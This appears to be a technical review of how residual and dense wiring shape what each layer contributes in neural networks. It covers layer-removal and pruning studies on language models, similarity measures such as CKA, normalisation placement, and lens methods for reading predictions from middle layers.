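Repeating a block can also test whether it performs a reusable step of refinement. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a trained network 20 extra times, scaling down its output to keep the values from growing too large. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, as expected if the block performs such a step. But there were only about 51 of these images, and the loss on the whole test set got worse.

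If all later blocks performed the same step, they could share one set of weights. Sharing the weights alone made the network worse, but with separate normalisation for each step, a 110-layer network with shared blocks had an error of 6.62%. An ordinary 110-layer network with three times as many weights had an error of 6.13%, and a 38-layer network with about as many weights as the shared network had 6.99%. The blocks therefore seem to do similar but not identical work.

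In this literature, a layer usually means an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer, so it contains two blocks. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, tested three accounts of what layers do in language models. The layers might build new features out of earlier ones (composition), follow a smooth path in small steps (a strict form of refinement), or make similar changes with different errors that partly cancel (ensemble averaging).

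In Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned the residual stream by almost 90 degrees, while the middle layers made small, even turns for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper models, each middle layer turned it less, whereas under composition we would expect a deeper model to keep the same early steps and add new ones after them. The directions of successive changes were only weakly related, which is evidence against a smooth path. The part of the loss that depends on depth fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Averaging predicts this, but small test networks learning a smooth path showed the same pattern when they had not finished training, so this result alone can't distinguish averaging from a smooth path.

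Liu and colleagues conclude that most middle layers act like an ensemble and that the first and last layers do something different. They leave open why this happens. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) proposes that nonlinearity in the attention sublayers is responsible.

This kind of ensemble is closer to Greff and colleagues' account than to the path view, because its members are layers rather than paths, and each contributes a noisy estimate of the same thing. Greff and colleagues derived the highway network's gates as the best way to average an old estimate with a new one. For most layers, then, the two explanations differ less than their names suggest, though neither describes the layers that make large changes.

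### Removing layers from language models

The appendix of *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) applies Veit and colleagues' deletion test to transformers, apparently for the first time. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other barely raised the perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi likewise found a few crucial "cornerstone" layers and many whose removal changed little.

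In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) ran GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million tokens of text with layers deleted or neighbouring layers swapped. Outside the sensitive layers at the ends, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original predictions. Swapping did less harm than deleting, so a middle layer is still useful slightly out of place. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is more robust because its training randomly switched off units and because each of its layers has fewer weights, but they did not separate these causes.

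Other researchers remove layers to make models smaller, which is called pruning. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores each layer by its Block Influence, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the layer's input and its output. A layer that leaves the direction of the residual stream almost unchanged scores near zero, and the lowest-scoring layers are removed first. These tend to be in the middle and later parts of the model, but the last layer is an exception. Removing it from Llama-2-7B raised the perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only its attention sublayer gave 7.65, and removing only its feed-forward sublayer gave 12.35, so nearly all the damage came from losing the feed-forward sublayer. Men and colleagues suggest that this sublayer is really part of the step that computes the logits.

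In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the run of consecutive layers whose input and output were most alike, then briefly trained the model to repair the damage. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then dropped suddenly to chance. The drop came after removing 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2, and 20% in Qwen models.

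Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, removing a layer that adds little should do little harm. If layer 40 hardly changes the stream, for example, layer 41 receives almost the same input when layer 40 is removed. Removing an early layer should do more harm, because every later layer then works from a changed input.

### What breaks first

In the same experiments, the repaired models' loss on ordinary text rose steadily as Gromov and colleagues removed layers, even while flat MMLU accuracy made half of a model look useless. Multiple-choice accuracy can hide such a change. If the probability of the right option falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and the other three options share the rest equally, the model still chooses the right one.

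Llama-2-70B got worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with any amount of pruning. Small errors building up over the long answers that GSM8K requires don't seem to explain this, since HellaSwag is multiple choice and accuracy on MMLU stayed flat even when the model had to write out its reasoning first. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge.

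In *ShortGPT*, Men and colleagues removed about 27% of Llama-2-7B. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 45.39 to 43.96, but its score for summarising news articles (XSum) fell from 19.40 to 0.67. The larger Llama-2-13B kept most of its ability to summarise after pruning. A later version of the paper uses one pruning method for multiple-choice tasks and another for generating text.

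Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Removing certain layers sharply lowered mathematics and programming scores but left summaries largely intact. These layers differed between models and between tasks.

A test of 200 questions, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", checked whether the models had lost arithmetic itself or only the ability to write a long solution. Only the first token of each answer counted. Removing a layer near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both the accuracy and the probability of the right token. Removing layer 23 of Qwen sharply increased unbalanced parentheses in its code. Pruning also often makes text repetitive or rambling, but that didn't explain these failures, because the text was still mostly fluent near the sharp drops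 in Qwen's and Llama's performance.

More training recovered only part of the loss. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of each model, then retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K solutions written by the original model. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning, and Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. They don't rule out full recovery with more data and computing power.

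According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), most studies of language models find redundancy in the middle-to-late layers, but recent work on Llama and Qwen shows that the pattern can change substantially with the objective used to measure it. A score for the whole model doesn't show which layers are important. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) derives such a score from the accumulated residual stream. Across eight models, the score was related to how many layers could be removed, although the relationship weakened after correcting for depth. The change in the score when one layer is removed was a worse guide than Block Influence to which layers to prune.

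### Removing the skip instead of the block

One can also keep the block and cut the skip connection around it. The later layers then receive only the block's output, as in a plain network.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in a transformer with one attention sublayer and one feed-forward sublayer. The model had learned to add two numbers modulo 113, where the sum wraps around to 0 when it reaches 113. It reads the two numbers followed by an equals sign, where it gives its answer.

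| What they set to zero | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00000024 |
| Skip around the feed-forward sublayer | 0.000000912 |
| Skip around attention | 19.1 |
| Attention heads | 24.3 |

Cutting the skip around attention made the model much worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, which would give a loss of about 4.7. Cutting the skip around the feed-forward sublayer nearly quadrupled a tiny loss but left the accuracy unchanged. The output of attention therefore reaches the logits almost entirely through the feed-forward sublayer, so this part of the model works like a plain network despite its residual connection.

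At the equals sign, the skip around attention carries only the embedding of the equals sign and its position, which are the same for every problem, so it contains nothing about the two numbers. Setting it to zero has a large effect because the feed-forward sublayer has learned to work with that constant added to its input. If Nanda and colleagues had replaced the skip with its average instead of zero, nothing would have changed, because the average of a constant is the constant. A large effect from setting something to zero can therefore mean that later layers depend on its being there, even though it carries no information about the input.

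This is a tiny model without layer normalisation, so the numbers don't carry over to large language models. But it shows that a trained network may barely use a skip connection in its architecture, and that one has to test each skip connection separately.

### From averages to single predictions

If removing a layer has a small average effect, the rest of the network can reach the same answer without it on most of the inputs tested. This is useful for making a model smaller and shows that not every layer performs an indispensable step, but it doesn't show that the layer does nothing. Pruning followed by retraining shows even less about the original layer, because the other layers may have learned to perform its function during retraining.

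The average also mixes inputs that need the layer with inputs that don't. Suppose a layer is essential for arithmetic, and 1% of the tokens in a test set are answers to sums. Removing the layer could make all of those answers wrong while overall accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token. Their range of 72–95% also means that the interventions changed between 5% and 28% of predictions, which may include the ones a researcher wants to explain.

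Testing whether a layer mattered for the label "cat" on one photograph requires running the network on that photograph with and without the layer, and comparing the logits as well as the final label. Even then, if the answer doesn't change, the network may not have used the layer, or later layers may have made up for its absence.

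## Which layers contribute most under each wiring?

Researchers can remove a layer to see whether the network still works without it, or measure how much each layer contributes while the network is intact. In most of the large language models studied this second way, early layers change the residual stream a lot and late layers only a little. In a densely connected image classifier, the final scores depend most on late layers. But these results come from different measures and different kinds of network, and the wiring explains only part of the contrast.

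### Four measures and what they miss

The simplest measure is the relative norm, the norm of a block's output divided by the norm of the stream it joins. The norm of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the stream is (3, 4) and a block adds (0, 1), the norms are 5 and 1, so the relative norm is 0.2. A block with a low relative norm can still matter. If "cat" and "dog" have almost the same logit, a tiny output in the right direction determines which logit is higher. A few unusual tokens can also dominate an average. The norm at the first token in Llama-3.1-8B peaks at 310 times its normal level, according to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*.

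The angle between the output and the stream, usually reported as its cosine (0.8 in this example), adds some information about direction. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, interpret a positive cosine as strengthening features already in the stream, a negative one as erasing them, and zero as writing something new. This is only a rough guide, because it reduces thousands of directions to one number. For example, an output of (4, −3) has a cosine of zero with a stream of (3, 4), but adding it more than doubles the first feature and cuts the second to a quarter.

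In a dense network, one can also compare the weights that a layer gives to each earlier output. This doesn't work for the other wirings, where a layer has no separate weights for each source. Weights alone don't determine how much a source contributes, because the contribution also depends on the values they multiply. A weight of 0.1 on a channel with the value 50 contributes 5, while a weight of 1 on a channel with the value 2 contributes 2.

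The fourth measure compares whole representations at two depths. The usual choice is centred kernel alignment (CKA), in the form that later studies take from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Suppose we run 1,000 pictures through a network. At each depth, we make a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers that records how similar the network's representations of every two pictures are. CKA measures how well the tables from two depths agree. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the representations, with one row per picture and the mean of each column subtracted, then

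$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It doesn't require the two layers to have the same number of units, and it stays the same if we rescale or rotate either representation.

CKA ignores rotations, so it can miss a real change. If a layer swapped the units for "cat" and "dog", the CKA between its input and output would be 1, but later layers would process cats as dogs and vice versa.

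Residual connections also make representations similar whatever the blocks compute, because each state contains all the earlier contributions. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* uses as a reference an idealised stream in which all updates have the same spread and are uncorrelated with each other. The CKA between the states after updates $l$ and $m$ is then $l/m$ for $l < m$. States 39 and 40 have a CKA of 0.975, even though update 40 is uncorrelated with the previous 39, and states 20 and 40 have a CKA of 0.5.

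Fifteen of the sixteen language models in that paper had states more alike than this, mainly because their updates were correlated. But similarity was also high before training. The paper's score, which falls as states become more alike, was 0.037 per layer for a trained OLMo-2-7B and 0.036 for the same model with random weights. High CKA across a residual network is therefore poor evidence that training left its layers doing little.

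CKA similarity can also be a poor guide to which layers matter. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, used it to choose pairs of neighbouring layers to remove from Amber-7B. Removing the most similar pair raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the least similar pair raised it to 26.9. In the other six models they tested, removing more similar pairs did tend to raise perplexity less.

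### The weight map of a dense network

Huang and colleagues trained a 40-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10 to find out whether layers use the early outputs that dense connections give them. The network has three densely connected blocks of 12 layers each. For each layer, they averaged the absolute weights on the channels from each earlier source in the same block and plotted the averages as a heat map.

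Every layer, including the transition layers between stretches, spread its weights over many sources, some of them very early. But layers in the second and third stretches consistently put the least weight per channel on the transition layer's output. Huang and colleagues concluded that many of those channels were redundant, which fits the good results of their compressed DenseNets, which have only half as many. The final classifier also used the whole last stretch, but its weights were concentrated on the latest layers. Huang and colleagues suggest that some high-level features appear only late in the network.

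The first two stretches may still contribute a lot. All of their information reaches the third stretch through the transition layer, which supplies 304 channels, compared with 12 from each later layer. Even if the classifier gave each of the 304 channels only a fifth of the weight it gave a channel from layer 12 of the last stretch, their combined weight would be about five times that layer's. The map can't show this because it shows averages per channel.

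Huang and colleagues call the average weight a surrogate for how much a layer depends on its sources. DenseNet normalises each channel before applying the weights, which makes the weights easier to compare, but it applies a learned scale and a ReLU between those two steps. A channel that the ReLU sets to zero for most images contributes little, however large its weight.

Two later papers found a stronger preference for nearby layers. *Sparsely Aggregated Convolutional Networks* (2018) repeated the map for a DenseNet of the same size and found that weights declined with distance, but not in the paper's own design, where each layer receives only a selection of earlier outputs. *Exploring Feature Reuse in DenseNet Architectures* (2018) limited each layer to a window of recent sources and varied its size from 2 to 13. With wide windows, layers tended to give the most weight to their nearest sources,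 and in the third stretch the weights fell steadily with distance. Direct access to an early output therefore doesn't make a network use it as much as a recent one, though none of these maps shows how removing the early output would affect a prediction.

### How much skips carry in image networks

Two networks with residual connections can rely on them to different degrees. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compares ResNets, the kind of residual network introduced by He and colleagues, with vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, treats each patch as a token, and computes the logits from an extra class token.

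Raghu and colleagues used CKA to measure the similarity between all pairs of layers in vision transformers and ResNets. In the transformers, similarity was fairly uniform, and even early and late layers were quite similar. The ResNets had distinct stages, with much less similarity between early and late layers. In comparisons between the two kinds of network, the lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled only about the lowest quarter of the transformer's.

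They then divided the norm of what each skip carried by the norm of the block's output, which gives the reciprocal of the relative norm. This ratio was much higher throughout a vision transformer than in a 50-layer ResNet, so the transformer's blocks made proportionally smaller changes.

The ratio also depended on the token. In the first half of the transformer, the skips mostly preserved the class token while the blocks substantially changed the patch tokens. The pattern reversed in the second half. Since the classifier uses the class token, the late blocks most change the representation used for the prediction. An average over all tokens would mostly reflect the patch tokens and could suggest that the early blocks change it most.

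To test whether skip connections cause the similarity between early and late layers, Raghu and colleagues trained vision transformers with no skips in one chosen layer. The layers before it remained similar to one another, as did the layers after it, but the two groups had very little similarity to each other. Leaving out the skips in a middle layer lowered performance by 4%.

The experiment with missing skips is better evidence about skips than the comparison with ResNets, because it kept the rest of the design the same. ResNets differ from transformers in many other ways. They use convolutions, which combine only neighbouring parts of an image, and they shrink the image grid between stages. The shrinking alone might account for some of their distinct stages. The networks with missing skips lost little performance, but they learned to work without those skips from the start. Cutting the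 same skips in a finished network might reduce performance more.

### Why late blocks change the stream less

Pre-norm gives every block an input of the same size, so at the start of training all blocks' outputs are about equally large. The stream keeps growing because adding each output makes it longer, unless the output points against the stream.

Suppose the embedding and every block output have norm 1 and are at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the stream has norm $\sqrt{l}$ when it reaches block $l$, so the relative norm of that block's output is $1/\sqrt{l}$.

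| Block | Norm of the stream it receives | Relative norm of its output | How far it turns the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 45° |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 27° |
| 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 11° |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 6° |

Block 100 would need an output ten times as large as block 1's to change the stream's direction by the same amount. Training could produce this by increasing the weights of late blocks. But most models are trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and Csordás and colleagues argue that it discourages such increases. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes the same argument and describes weak late layers as a structural consequence of adding every output to one stream.

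Blocks 1 and 100 have equally large direct shares of the final stream in this example, even though the stream grows with depth. After 100 blocks, the stream has a norm of about 10 and contains 100 outputs of norm 1. The normalisation before the logits divides all of these outputs by the same amount. Block 1 also changes the input of the 99 blocks after it. A low relative norm late in the network therefore mainly limits how much a block can change the input of later blocks.

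In real networks, the blocks' outputs aren't orthogonal to one another, and training changes their sizes. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) tracked the variance of the residual stream, which is roughly its squared norm divided by its width. In a 12-layer model with 130 million parameters, the variance stayed fairly stable in the early layers during training but rose to as much as 175 in the last layer.

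They summarise the growth as exponential in the number of layers, but they prove only that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially, assuming normally distributed and independent activations and weights. The example in the table already has linear growth. If the growth were exponential, the combined effect of late layers on the gradient would approach a limit as more were added, and very deep layers would do almost nothing but copy their input. With linear growth, their bound on the gradient keeps rising with depth, so the strength of the effect is less certain than its direction.

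### What late layers do in Llama and Qwen

Csordás and colleagues measured layers in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten mathematics problems from GSM8K. The relative norm of each layer's output was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The cosine changed at about the same depth. After a short positive phase near the start, layers in the first half mostly erased parts of the stream, while those in the second half strengthened its existing content.

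They then skipped one layer at a time and recorded how each later layer responded. If layer $l$ normally adds $u_l$ to the stream, and adds $\tilde{u}_l$ when an earlier layer is missing, the effect on layer $l$ is

$$\frac{\lVert u_l - \tilde{u}_l \rVert}{\lVert u_l \rVert}$$

They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts so that a layer needed only occasionally would still show up. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the output of later layers much more than skipping one in the second half. Yet layers in the second half mattered about as much as those in the first for the model's predictions at the current token. This would be expected if late layers add directly to the answer and depend little on one another's output.

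Skipping a layer in the second half of the model only at earlier tokens had almost no effect on what the model computed for later tokens, except for a few layers near the very top. Some decline with depth is inevitable in any transformer, because a layer's output at one token can affect later tokens only through attention in the layers above, and the last layer has none above it. But this doesn't explain why the effect dropped so sharply halfway through.

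Csordás and colleagues also found no evidence that harder problems use more layers. The depth at which layers had their influence did not increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in multi-step questions. They also trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the much smaller 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, for example the middle of one with the middle of the other. They conclude that a deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers, though they made this comparison on only one pair of models.

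Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated much of this work on Qwen 2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers and found a similar pattern. The cosine usually turned positive between 56% and 75% of the way through the model, and this point did not shift consistently with model size, task difficulty or training for long written reasoning. But by two measures based on predictions read from middle layers, the change mostly came between 75% and 97%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. The claim that the second half of a model is underused therefore depends partly on which measure is used to locate the change.

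None of this means that layers work independently throughout a model. Kim and Lim measured how much of a layer's output exists only because of the layers before it. For layers $i$ and $j$ with outputs $g_i$ and $g_j$, they compute

$$g_j(h + g_i(h)) - g_j(h)$$

which is zero if layer $j$ would write the same thing without layer $i$. In the earlier example of nonlinear blocks, where block 2 adds 1.21 after block 1 but only 1 without it, the difference is 0.21. For larger groups, they subtract everything that smaller groups within them can explain.

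During training, the joint part for two neighbouring layers in Pythia-410M grew from 0.35 to 0.62 times the size of the second layer's output. For three layers, it grew from 0.14 to 0.54. Deleting the joint part always hurt predictions more than deleting a random direction of the same size. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting it for three layers multiplied the perplexity by 809, compared with 2 for the random direction. The differences in Amber-7B were much smaller.

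Kim and Lim's results are compatible with those of Csordás and colleagues. In Pythia-410M, the joint computation was concentrated in layers fairly near the start. In Llama, skipping a layer in that part of the network had the largest effects on later layers. However, Kim and Lim measured only neighbouring layers, so their results provide little evidence about joint computation between distant ones.

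### Does the normalisation decide which layers matter?

Sun and colleagues argue that pre-norm is the root cause of weak late layers. They removed layers one at a time from DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-2-13B, all pre-norm models, and found that many layers beyond the 18th made little difference to MMLU scores. The residual stream also changed direction less in late layers. In BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, removing late layers hurt performance more than removing early ones.

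BERT differs from the other models in age, training objective and the test used, so Sun and colleagues trained two 130M Llama-style models that differed only in the position of their normalisation. In the post-norm model, early layers were similar to one another and removing them did little harm, while late layers were more distinct and more important. In the pre-norm model, late layers were similar, and most layers after the first were dispensable. *Mix-LN* (2024) had reported the same reversal in a similar comparison.

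In the layer-normalisation comparison at this size, the post-norm and pre-norm models predicted text almost equally well, with perplexities of 26.95 and 26.73 respectively. Both models have residual connections, but their most important layers are at opposite ends of the network, which suggests that residual wiring alone doesn't make late layers weak. This evidence doesn't extend to large models, because post-norm training failed at 250M parameters and above in the same experiments.

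Sun and colleagues then tried to make late layers more useful with LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalised input to layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$. The scaling kept the variance in the last layer of the 130M model at about 25 instead of 175. Perplexity fell from 26.73 to 25.76 in that model and from 17.02 to 15.71 in a 1B model. Removing late layers from the 130M model also did more damage with the scaling than without it, which suggests that those layers were contributing more.

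The reason for this isn't obvious, because dividing a block's input also makes its output smaller. If we shrink the outputs in the earlier table by the same factors, the stream grows more slowly, but the relative norm at block 100 falls from 0.1 to 0.04. Late blocks would therefore have even less influence at the start of training, so any increase in their influence has to come from what they learn.

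Later results for LayerNorm Scaling are mixed. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it did not discernibly improve the use of late layers, and found some evidence that it moved computation towards earlier ones. The paper suggests that sensitivity to model size may explain why its results differ from those of Sun and colleagues. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested several designs with up to 512 layers. LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, whereas ordinary pre-norm kept improving up to 256 and got worse only at 512.

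These findings cast more doubt on the proposed fix than on the claim that deeper layers contribute less in pre-norm models. In controlled experiments with models of the same width, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also found that deeper pre-norm models had higher variance in their last layer and less effective layers. Adding layers can still help, however. Across 132 language models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper ones performed better even after accounting for width, and the pre-norm models in *LayerRoPE* benefited from far more layers than most language models have.

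### How much is due to the wiring?

The states in a residual network resemble one another because of the wiring. An untrained network shows the same similarity, and leaving out the skip connections in a vision transformer breaks it. However, the wiring does not determine which layers contribute most. That can change with the training procedure as well as the position of the normalisation. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* studied models that start shallow and gain layers during training. On most tests, the late layers of these models had more influence than those of models trained at full depth from the start.

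Models with the same wiring and the same kind of normalisation can still differ in which layers contribute most. Csordás and colleagues found that late layers contributed more than early ones in Qwen 3 32B. The early layers seemed to collect information without building much on each other's results from previous tokens, and the model began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40. Its late layers still had little effect on later tokens, as in the other models. Csordás and colleagues don't identify why Qwen differs.

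Comparing the greater weight on late layers in DenseNet with the small late updates in Llama is therefore risky. The DenseNet result describes the weights of a classifier that sorts small images into ten classes, while the Llama result describes the sizes of updates in a model that predicts text. A late block in Llama could have a low relative norm and still add a lot to the winning logit. Attributing the difference to the wiring would require training plain, residual and dense networks on the same task with the same normalisation, then measuring each layer's effect on the output in the same way, which none of these studies did.

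## Can a prediction be read off at a middle layer?

To learn what a layer's output means, and not just how large it is, researchers take the representation after a middle layer and translate it into a prediction, as if the network ended there. Whether the translation works depends partly on how the layers are connected. Even when it works, finding that "cat" is the top prediction after layer 20 doesn't show that layer 20 produced the answer.

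### Why adding keeps coordinates in common

A network computes its logits by multiplying its final representation by a fixed matrix, called the unembedding in language models. The "cat" logit is high when the representation points in the direction of the matrix's "cat" row. The same matrix gives sensible results at layer 20 only if that layer represents "cat" in roughly the same direction.

In a plain network, unit 1 can stand for something different in every layer, because training doesn't favor any order of the units. Suppose unit 1 of layer 20 stands for fur and unit 2 for feathers. If we swap the two units, and also swap the weights layer 21 applies to them, the network computes the same output for every input. More generally, we can replace $W_{20}$ with $PW_{20}$ and $W_{21}$ with $W_{21}P^{-1}$ for any permutation $P$ without changing the loss.

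In a residual network, the same swap would cause errors. Block 20 would add its evidence for fur to the coordinate where earlier blocks put evidence for feathers, and every later block reads the sum. To keep the output the same, we would have to swap the two coordinates in the embedding, in every block and in the unembedding. Which coordinate stands for fur is still arbitrary, but it has to be the same coordinate at every depth.

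This is only a tendency, because a block can move a feature by subtracting it from one direction and adding it to another. Doing so takes a large output, which weight decay discourages but doesn't prevent. The high CKA between layers of residual networks doesn't show that features keep their directions either, because CKA ignores rotations. A direct test is to try reading predictions from the middle layers.

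### Linear probes

A linear probe avoids the problem of coordinates by learning a new set of output weights for each layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compute

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W h_l + b)$$

and train $W$ and $b$ on labelled examples, without changing the network. A probe assumes only that a weighted sum of the layer's activations can separate the classes, so it works with any wiring.

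In a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, probes were attached after each of the 16 blocks. Their error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, and almost every block lowered it. Part of this drop may be an artefact of the probes' size. Each channel was averaged over the whole image to keep the probes small, and later blocks have up to eight times as many channels, so their probes had more inputs. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% over six blocks that all had 1,024 channels.

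A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, so its error can fall from layer to layer without the network gaining information about the image. Each successive state of a plain or residual network is a bottleneck state, so information can only stay the same or shrink from one to the next.

When a long skip connection passes over a layer, later layers can use information that is missing from that layer's output. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network to classify handwritten digits, which was too deep to train normally, and added one skip past the entire first half. The network then learned the task, but probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half, even though its weights were not zero. The later layers got their information through the skip, so we can't infer from a failed probe at layer 60 of this network what layer 70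 can use.

A successful probe can also be misleading. In a small, untrained image network with random weights, the error of Alain and Bengio's probes on handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2%. Most of the improvement came from the first ReLU. Good probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network learned to represent the classes, because the probe itself is trained to classify them.

### The logit lens

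The logit lens, which dates from 2020, trains nothing. It applies a language model's own final normalisation and unembedding $W_U$ to the residual stream after layer $l$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

In a pre-norm transformer, the real prediction uses $h_l$ plus the outputs of all later blocks. The lens sets those outputs to zero, so it gives the prediction the model would make if we removed all later blocks. It assumes a shared residual basis at all depths (*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, 2026). We can also apply the unembedding to a single block's output, which raises the question of how to divide the logits among blocks.

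On GPT-2, the logit lens gives predictions that move fairly steadily towards the final one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it works much less well on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. These models also have residual connections, so a shared stream alone does not make every layer readable.

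Readouts that look sensible can still be biased. Suppose the logits for "cat" and "dog" are 2 and 1 after layer 20, and the later blocks add 3 to "dog" on every input. The lens shows "cat", although the state after layer 20 already leads to "dog". The lens omits a constant that the later blocks always add, and setting a constant skip to zero causes the same problem.

Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the probability of each token over a large body of text and comparing the lens's averages with the model's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the outputs of two Pythia models, one with 160 million parameters and the other with 12 billion, differed by 0.0068 bits. A change in the top word from one layer to the next may therefore come from a fixed bias at that depth rather than from the input.

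### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both problems by learning a matrix $A_l$ and a constant $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

In the example, $b_l$ would add 3 to the "dog" logit. The matrix accounts for features that change direction between layer $l$ and the end. Belrose and colleagues trained the matrix and $b_l$ to match the model's own final probabilities instead of the correct next tokens, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning information that the model lacks. The lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text much better.

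The learned matrices also provide a test of whether layers share coordinates. In Pythia 12B, a translation trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a small loss of accuracy. It did worse on layers whose activations varied in different directions, and these were generally further away. Residual connections seem to keep coordinates similar between neighbouring layers while allowing them to change gradually over the whole depth.

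Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. They found the directions in the stream that most influenced the lens, replaced the model's activations along each direction with their average, and measured how the final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens and the model generally rely on the same features, but it doesn't show that the model uses the word the lens displays for a particular prompt.

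The choice of lens also affects the depth at which an answer seems to appear. Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which the top answer stopped changing, and compared it with how late in training Pythia 12B had settled on that answer. For a task on duplicate questions, the rank correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The model and the questions were the same, so at least one lens must have given a poor estimate of the layer at which the model reached its answers.

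The tuned lens can also show an answer before the model has computed it. Its matrix learns whatever best predicts the output, including steps that later layers have yet to carry out. If the stream contains "Texas" and the model will later turn this into "Austin", the lens may learn to make the same jump. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the output and was less useful than the logit lens for finding those steps.

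### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a lens based on what the later layers do to a small change in the stream. The Jacobian is a matrix of slopes that gives, for each number in the stream after layer $l$, how much each number in the final stream would change if we nudged it. They average this matrix over 1,000 prompts, over token positions $t$, and over the current and all later positions $t'$:

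$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l))$$

This method requires no training beyond computing the average. In the path view, the gradient within one token's stream from layer $l$ to the end is a sum over paths, and the path that skips every later block contributes the identity matrix $I$. The logit lens sets $J_l = I$, so it keeps only that path. A plain network has no such path, which also explains why the logit lens has no basis there.

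Averaging over prompts is meant to separate what an activation generally disposes the model to say from the activation's effect in one context. Since the average includes later positions, *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against reading the result as a prediction of the next token. The readout shows words the model could go on to use. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" was the top word over a range of layers. In the last few layers, the readout changed to the next token of the sentence.

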